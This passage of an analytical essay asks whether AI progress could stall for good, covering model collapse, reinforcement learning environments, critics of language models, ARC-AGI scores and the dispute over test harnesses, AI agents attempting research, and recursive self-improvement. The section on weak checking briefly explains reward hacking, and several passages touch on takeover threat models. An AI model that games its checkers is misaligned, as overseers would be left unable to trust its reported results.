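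There are signs that good text has become scarce. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying old books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. New web text is also less likely to have been written by a person. *Model Collapse* (2026), a blog post from The AI Downside, cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of machine writing.

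Models still kept improving through 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that finding enough data for training runs in 2030 would be challenging but "surmountable", with help from images, video and synthetic data. Whether that is right depends largely on what happens when models train on the output of other models.

### Model collapse

OpenAI's models were reportedly producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is about 36 trillion a year, more than the largest published training sets of the time. If this text were as useful for training as human writing, it would end the shortage of training data.

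Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that models get worse when each is trained on text generated by the one before. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions some rare fact, and that a model which has learned the text perfectly writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained in the same way. Over the generations, rare things disappear and common ones make up more of the text. Shumailov and colleagues show that in the simplest mathematical case, the process ends with a model that produces the same output every time. Real networks also make errors of their own, which later generations learn as if they were true.

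To test this, they took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. They trained the next generation on that data set and repeated the process for nine generations.

They measured each generation's perplexity on the real articles. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The original model scored 115 before training on the articles and 34 afterwards. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the prompt was a passage about church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. By the fifth generation the output was a list of languages, and by the ninth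 it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The decline is real, but the test conditions were harsh. Each generation trained only on the previous generation's output, and the text generation method favoured the most probable continuations, which removes rare wording faster than ordinary sampling does. Even so, the later generations did better than a model that had never trained on the articles. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random tenth of the original articles at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

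### Replacing the human text or adding to it

A developer has no reason to throw away the human text after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They worked out the difference in a simple case, linear regression, where each round fits a linear formula to data and the next round's data come from that formula plus fresh noise. If *c* is the error after training on real data alone, the error after *n* rounds is:

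replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, and because the error is squared, their noise counts for 1/*i*². The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With *c* set to 1, the errors are:

| Round | Replace the data each time | Only synthetic data, but more each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
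| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping all the data prevents collapse, but in this case the synthetic data never help. The error after a hundred rounds is 63 per cent higher than with the real data alone, so a developer who had run out of human text would have been better off stopping at round one.

Their experiments were slightly more encouraging. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The loss rose when each model's output replaced the earlier stories, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to them. With pictures of faces, replacing the data led the models to produce the same face repeatedly. Accumulating the data only slowed the decline, and later generations lost details such as glasses.

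Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied regression and reached a more pessimistic result. If even 1 per cent of the training data is synthetic, a model can stop improving as its training set grows, and larger models can make the problem worse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms this for stochastic gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step weight adjustment that developers use, but finds that training in two stages avoids the problem.

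These results are compatible because the researchers define collapse differently. *Position* (2025), a paper that criticises the popular alarm about collapse, counts eight definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still helps. The error can stay bounded even when extra data adds nothing, so the question that matters for a plateau is whether more data still helps.

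*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) provides the best evidence on that question because it covers training at a more realistic scale. It found that human text rephrased by a model usually helped. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often did harm, even when natural text made up most of the mixture. Synthetic text can therefore extend the supply of human text, but it hasn't replaced it.

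At worst, model collapse could stop developers from improving their models. They keep their old models and data, so a bad generation wastes one training run, and text collected before 2022 remains usable.

### Answers that a program can check

Sampling from a model can only lose information, but checking the samples adds some. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time. It makes a hundred attempts at each problem, and a program discards the wrong answers. Training on the remaining answers makes the model better at that kind of problem, so the next round starts from a higher level.

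DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from data it generated by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. Programming offers more material for this method. In an example from *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, a model tries to fix a fault in a public software project, and the project's tests show whether the fix works. The essay calls generating and filtering data this way the cornerstone of the later stages of training, and says it has begun to reach the main stage too.

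Developers now pay for such tasks on a large scale. A reinforcement learning environment combines a place to work, such as a copy of a sales database, with tasks and a way of grading them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They report that mathematics and programming came first, and that office work is now a major area of growth. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

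People still write much of this material. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, one supplier claims 2.5 million hours of expert work in a single quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 people working full time. The industry could spend far more on data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, developers pay very little for data compared with the tens of billions they spend on compute, though the gap probably narrows if the data figure includes their own staff and computing time.

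Reinforcement learning depends on reliable checkers and on compute, since the model learns so little from each attempt. The amount that people have written no longer limits this kind of training.

### Where checking is weak

Musk himself raised the difficulty when he asked how anyone would know whether a model had invented an answer. Small flaws in a checker matter a great deal when most attempts are wrong. In the example above, if the checker accepts 1 per cent of the wrong answers, every hundred attempts yield one right answer and about one wrong one, so about half of the new training material is false. If it accepts 10 per cent, about nine-tenths is false. Training also strengthens any trick that passes the checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as a top concern.

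No program can reliably judge whether legal advice was wise or a research question was worth asking. A year-long project gives one result a year, and a failure doesn't show which decision was the mistake. In a laboratory or a factory, each attempt uses up materials and takes as long as the physical process does. If a shortage of data does put a ceiling on AI, the ceiling is most likely to be in these kinds of work.

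METR tested the difference in August 2025 on 18 tasks from real software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because it fell short on things the tests didn't cover, such as documentation and code quality.

Later results on professional work were better. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped write OpenAI's GDPval test, which contains over 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. According to SemiAnalysis, experts choose between a model's answer and a human professional's. OpenAI reported that the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons in September 2025, and in about 71 per cent that December. Gains had therefore carried over to work that no program can check, at least for well-specified tasks that took a person several hours.

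Whole projects were much harder. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 freelance jobs that had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This is one organisation's judgement about one kind of work, and a model could fall short of that standard and still be very useful.

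None of these tests can show that a lack of data caused the failures. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a sceptical essay from September 2025, examines the claim that poor environments have been holding models back and that good ones would bring a jump in ability. If models still failed at long projects with better environments, the cause would more likely be the method.

A data ceiling of this kind would protect people from some dangers more than others. Models would keep getting better at hacking, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. The AIs in Karnofsky's argument also have to earn money, manage allies and carry out plans that last for years, and the ceiling could hold them back at those tasks. It would do less against misuse, because a group of terrorists can supply the judgement and the laboratory work itself.

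### Decades or millennia

Cappelen and colleagues reply to the data argument only that it bears more on decades than on millennia. People will write much more text over 3,000 years, but that only weakly supports the reply. Villalobos and colleagues' lower estimate is that people uploaded 180 trillion tokens of text in 2024. At that rate, 3,000 years would add about 170 times as much text as the whole web held that year. If developers' use of text grew 2.4-fold a year, it would increase 170-fold in under six years.

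So the reply assumes that someone will find a way of learning that needs much less data. Ord points out that children show this is possible. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day has taken in about 220 million by the age of twenty, while Llama 3.1 trained on roughly 12 trillion, some 55,000 times as many. Much of that gap may exist because evolution has prepared the child's brain to learn, and engineers could take a long time to supply the equivalent. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* suggests that AI systems could find the better method themselves, which would shorten the delay.

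The reply also depends on the assumption that slow feedback does not permanently prevent good judgement. This seems safe up to the human level, since judges, generals and company directors learn from a few cases whose results take years to appear. It is less certain above that level, because nobody can learn how a thirty-year project turns out in less than thirty years. However, a million copies of one system could each follow a different project and share what they learned.

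## Whether present methods are a dead end

More chips and better data help only if the training method can turn them into the abilities that models still lack. Several well-known researchers think that large language models will never reach general intelligence, however far developers scale them, and that people will have to find another design. Cappelen and colleagues mention one form of this view, that larger models will never learn to plan, as a reply that defenders of the plateau could give.

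### What the critics think is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks language models cannot reason or plan reliably. He argues that a neural network learns which patterns tend to occur together, while reasoning needs rules that hold in every case, including new ones. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), he expects progress to require a return to symbolic systems, programs that store facts and apply explicit rules to them.

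In June 2025 Marcus took a study by Apple researchers as strong support for his view. The researchers gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved short stacks and failed completely on tall ones, although the procedure is the same at every height. Critics replied that the test required the models to write out every move. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, that is about 330,000 tokens, more than any of the models could write in one answer.

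A person would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves, but could write a short program that makes them all correctly. So could a language model with access to a computer. Marcus thinks such combinations vindicate his view, since the program supplies the explicit rules. He may be right, but the limits of the models alone are then much less reassuring, because developers already give their models computers to use. He has not changed his mind about the models themselves, and in September 2026 the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

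Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, sees learning from text as the problem. In February 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left to start a company that builds world models, which are systems that learn how physical situations develop by watching them and predicting what comes next. In September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy, he still held that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

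LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 come to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, a small child has received more data than a large language model, and the child's data shows how objects behave. But children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around, so its amount can't be what makes intelligence possible. Developers also now train their models on images and video.

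He also argues that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and models that reason at length often detect errors and backtrack.

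Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence, argues that models generalise far worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could rely on adding text and compute, and said the field had now returned to an age of research. He described a model that fixes a fault in a program and introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He compared such models to a student who has practised 10,000 hours for programming contests, and said a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

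Soon after the interview, Sutskever clarified that he expected scaling to keep producing improvements rather than stall, but that something important would still be missing. This makes his forecast hard to check, because scores on most tests could keep rising even if he is right.

### A survey of researchers

Many AI researchers had doubts like these in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. According to Brookings, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

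The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI, so the 76 per cent may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If half of the respondents answered the question on AGI, 76 per cent of them would be about 180 people. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at the human level, which is close to Marcus's position.

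The result is better evidence about scaling than about AGI, because a researcher who expects a new design to produce AGI in ten years would give the same answer as one who never expects AGI. Forecasts of this kind are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts' answers change substantially with the wording of the question, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. In one series of surveys, researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

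### Puzzles designed to expose the gap

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, devised a test in 2019 that bears on all three criticisms. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so his puzzles had to be ones that nobody could have practised. They became the ARC-AGI series, which the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. There have been three versions:

| Version | What the test-taker does | Typical time for a person | Early AI score | Later AI score |
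|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 30 seconds | about 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules to combine | 5 minutes | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Works out an unfamiliar game without instructions | 8 minutes | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

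Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent by brute-force search, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records no real advance on that until 2024. Enlarging language models didn't help, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

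Extra computation at the time of answering raised the scores. In 2024 the prize-winning team reached 53.5 per cent with a program that continued training on each puzzle it was given. That December OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more compute. The sceptics were right that more pre-training would not be enough on this test, but developers needed only a few years to find an addition that was.

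ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and required more steps of reasoning. The foundation tested it on more than 400 people, who between them solved every puzzle, though the average person scored about 60 per cent. The best AI score rose from 3.0 to 92.5 per cent in fourteen months.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most a few keys and a click, and nobody explains the controls or even the aim. Each game has several levels, and the opening one is easy so that players can discover how the game works. The foundation scores a level by comparing moves:

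level score = (moves a typical successful person needed ÷ moves the AI used)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 6.7 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.50 per cent.

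The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. It kept only the games that met this standard. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games.

### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. The foundation used a deliberately plain one for ARC-AGI-3. This harness passed the model's visible reply on to the next turn, but not its private reasoning.

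OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

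The foundation had good reason to be cautious. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness after studying a few of the games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Scores achieved with such a harness mostly reflect how well its designers understood particular games.

OpenAI's two settings are not specific to any game, and the company uses them in its own products. ARC Prize has since accepted that both setups measure something meaningful. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives Astra's best result as 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's memory features. Memory made more difference than reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the memory features even without extended reasoning.

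Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that comparison, which TNW had also printed, mixes scores from the two harnesses. On the same harness, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

The standard harness is the fairer way to compare different companies' models. For judging whether AI will plateau, the higher figure matters more, because anyone who wanted to do harm with a model would switch its memory on, and a weakness that this removes would not stop them.

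The result also surprised the test's makers, who had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games they finished. With the memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and the order in which actions had to be taken. Given a computer in a separate trial, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that solved mazes and one that predicted how patrolling guards would move. This shows some ability to build a model of a new world by acting in it, which LeCun says language models lack, though these worlds have only 16 colours and a handful of rules.

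The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried.

### What a perfect score leaves open

High scores can come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of grid puzzles, check the solutions by program and train the model on the successful reasoning, until few new puzzles are unfamiliar to it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as ARC does, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the name of the test. This suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training, though it doesn't prove that Google set out to beat the test.

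The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games unlike the public ones. That rules out memorising the answers but not training on large numbers of invented games, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did that.

Even a legitimate perfect score covers only a narrow kind of problem. Each game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the player sees the result of a move immediately. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The abilities that Marcus and Sutskever have in mind show up best in tasks where nobody has defined success.

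### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems of that sort in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on specialised chips to produce a paper on each. It could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

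They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or hand-made data sets and dropped them when they failed. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

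The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a different experiment. They ignored plain instructions too, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

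The agents did better at the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, and people had to fix only one fault, in the software that ran the agent. Nine of the eleven research colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. A year earlier, Brookings had found "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, but by the summer of 2026 they could do most of the technician's part.

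The sample is two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Such conferences reject most papers, though these scores were well below what acceptance requires. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not specific to one model. They had not yet tried Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

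It is harder to say whether the failures reveal a missing ability or a lack of training, and the paper's authors disagree about it. If an AI reviewer can recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train agents to do better. That would get round the shortage of automatic checkers that limits reinforcement learning. But the reviewer in this experiment was given only bad papers, so the results don't show whether it was judging quality or rejecting everything.

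Earlier models were also unreliable. Brookings reported in July 2025 that GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 60 for GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's then-newest reasoning models did worse than their predecessors. Those models are long out of date, but they show that a gain in reasoning can come with a loss in accuracy. Like a shortage of data, unreliability would hold back an AI takeover more than misuse.

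### Why a stall of language models may not protect anyone

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with the critics that language models will fall short. He denies that this is reassuring. His argument, which he set out in 2023, runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain shows that human abilities are physically possible on modest hardware, so people will eventually build AI that transforms the world.
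2. If language models lack something essential, developers will build that AI by another method.
3. The case for fearing very capable AI is older than language models and doesn't depend on them.
4. The other method could arrive within 10 or 20 years, and could be harder to control.
5. A plateau of language models is therefore little reason to expect that humanity will be safe.

The brain is evidence for the opening step, and none of the three critics rejects it. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that are trying to build a replacement for present methods. The critics predict that one family of systems will fail. Anyone who cites them in support of a technical plateau must also claim that every other family will fail, which they don't believe.

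The timing is much less certain. Byrnes reasons that the field changes beyond recognition every decade or two, which is long enough for people to invent a method, refine it and scale it up. For example, researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. But good ideas can also go unnoticed for a long time. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, an efficient way of calculating with probabilities, in 1982, but Byrnes thinks computers of the 1960s could have run it. Researchers have also known for decades that people plan by breaking large aims into smaller ones, but they haven't got machines to do it well. Byrnes uses these cases to show that important ideas remain undiscovered, but they also show that the wait could be long. A wait of fifty years would not be surprising, though a technical plateau would require one of several thousand.

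Byrnes expects the next method to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks generally makes AI less safe. A language model begins by imitating people, while a system that learned mainly from rewards might have little in common with them. An unknown method could turn out to be easier to control, but Byrnes replies that he has a particular kind of brain-like system in mind, so his concern depends on whether he is right about what comes next.

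Part of that guess has already come true within the present method. When Byrnes wrote, reinforcement learning was a minor last step in training language models, but developers have used it heavily since 2024. Either this supplied some of what was missing, in which case the models may not stall where he expected, or the kind of reinforcement learning that matters is still to come.

He also thinks that a better algorithm would need no more compute than GPT-4 did, and perhaps much less. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, so the machines already exist. If he is right, there would be little warning even after years in which language models seemed to have stalled, because a developer who found the method could scale it up at once and run a very large number of copies.

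In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He explained that chess programs get stronger every year and will never take over the world. Language models might likewise improve indefinitely at some things and stay bad at others that matter. Like Sutskever's forecast, this one is consistent with almost any rise in scores. Such uneven abilities also make the safe level harder to judge, because the models could still be misused. Byrnes admitted in 2023 that he had only recently considered whether language models might be dangerous enough despite their faults, though he doubted it.

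### Whether today's models speed the search

One reply to Byrnes is that language models, even if they are a dead end themselves, should help people find the next method sooner by making it faster to write code, read papers and run experiments. Byrnes was unimpressed in 2023, when he classed coding assistants with the standard programming tools that researchers already had and said he had got little useful work out of GPT-4 beyond copy-editing.

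He also saw an effect in the opposite direction, since scaling language models takes money and talented people that might otherwise go into looking for something new. On balance he thought a pause in scaling would lead to more progress in algorithms. This implies that a stall would too, as researchers with nothing left to gain from larger models turned to other ideas. That holds only while investors keep funding them, and in past AI winters many stopped.

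The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that his comparison with ordinary tools is out of date. The agents ran hundreds of experiments unattended and wrote up the results, which no programming library could do. But their help was limited, because they did the engineering and chose badly what to engineer. If a researcher spends 80 per cent of a project on engineering and 20 per cent on deciding what to try, even an agent that did all the engineering instantly would make the project only five times faster. If engineering takes half the time, such an agent would make the project only twice as fast.

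Even a doubling matters a great deal, because a plateau is permanent only if no new idea ever ends it. When engineering takes little effort, researchers can also test ideas that weren't worth the time before, including unfashionable ones from people without a laboratory. The search for another method would then depend mainly on how often someone has a good idea, until AI systems can supply those too.

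## Whether AI could break its own stall

If AI systems can supply new ideas as well as engineering, they might end a stall themselves. Cappelen and colleagues raise this kind of recursive self-improvement as their first challenge to the technical plateau, and they think it could lead to exponential growth in intelligence.

Most of the debate since has been about whether AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a few years or less. A technical plateau requires much more than the absence of such an explosion. If AI improved itself so slowly that it took 500 years to become dangerous, those who doubted the explosion would be right, but AI would not have stalled for good.

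### The argument for an explosion

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that this machine could design better machines than people can, and that its successors could do better still. He concluded that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make".

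Chalmers restated the argument in steps:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he means within decades. He bases the step from human-level AI to something better on the fact that most ways of building AI can be improved. If a developer reaches human level by training a system, better training will probably take the system past that level.

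The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more able than the last, ability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21 per cent.

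He sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- Structural obstacles prevent the loop from working. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles keep the gains narrow. Programming ability might feed on itself without improving the ability to wage war or solve social problems.
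- Manifestation obstacles stop people or machines from using an ability they have, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he thinks a lack of motivation is most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. A stall for that reason would be closer to a cultural plateau than a technical one.

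He argues against diminishing returns with the example of Alan Turing. Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, he says, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. He adds that even if returns did diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

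Chalmers also notes that the loop could in principle start below human level, with a system that has much less overall ability than a person but can design a better system. He isn't sure that any such system is possible. If one is, models that stopped improving well short of general human ability might still be good enough at AI research to get progress going again.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person assumes far too much growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks predicting such growth requires very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off.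 In 1960, for example, researchers fitted the same kind of curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite by 2026.

He expects slower growth mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each further catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one.

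The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

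Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up all the others, in an algorithm or a research project. Building chip factories and power stations takes time too, and the physical limits on chips that earlier sections described would apply to machines designing their own hardware.

Thorstad's last objection is that each addition of computing power improves ability less than the one before. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced at best steady gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

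He does not accept the Turing example either. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. It also depends on equating intelligence with the ability to design machines, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but Thorstad does not argue for a plateau. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If AI needs to improve only a little more to become dangerous, that concession is enough to defeat the argument for a plateau.

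*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay that makes a popular version of the case, argues that one constraint is enough to stop growth from being exponential, and that compute, algorithms, data, the pace of experiments and the unpredictability of the world are all constraints. Its author expects AI to level off at the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know, but millions of copies of such a person would be well above the safe level. One reader replied that the curve will flatten, but far above human ability. The argument that growth must end somewhere does not show which of them is right.

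*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophical critics of the hypothesis, argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what models can do, in ways that affect safety, within a short time.

### A simple model of the loop

A small model shows how hard ideas can become before self-improvement stops mattering. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work developers get from a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into it. Then suppose

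A = R^r

The exponent r measures how much A grows as total research effort grows. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles A. If r is smaller, doubling A takes more than twice the effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to A:

dR/dt = A

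To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each time A doubles, effort also arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 53 years |
| 1.0 | the same | about 10 years |
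| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 6 years |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about nine years. This is physically impossible, so some other limit would have to apply before then.

With r at 0.7, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling. Software would be 33 times better after ten years, about 4,200 times better after a century, and about 11 million times better after 3,000 years. So even if Thorstad is right that there will be no explosion, AI research could still carry AI past the dangerous level within the time a technical plateau has to last.

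The model has a ceiling only if we add an assumption, such as a best possible program for a given set of chips. Such a program must exist, since no software can get unlimited work out of a fixed machine. But today's methods are probably far from it, since a child learns a language from far fewer words than AI systems do.

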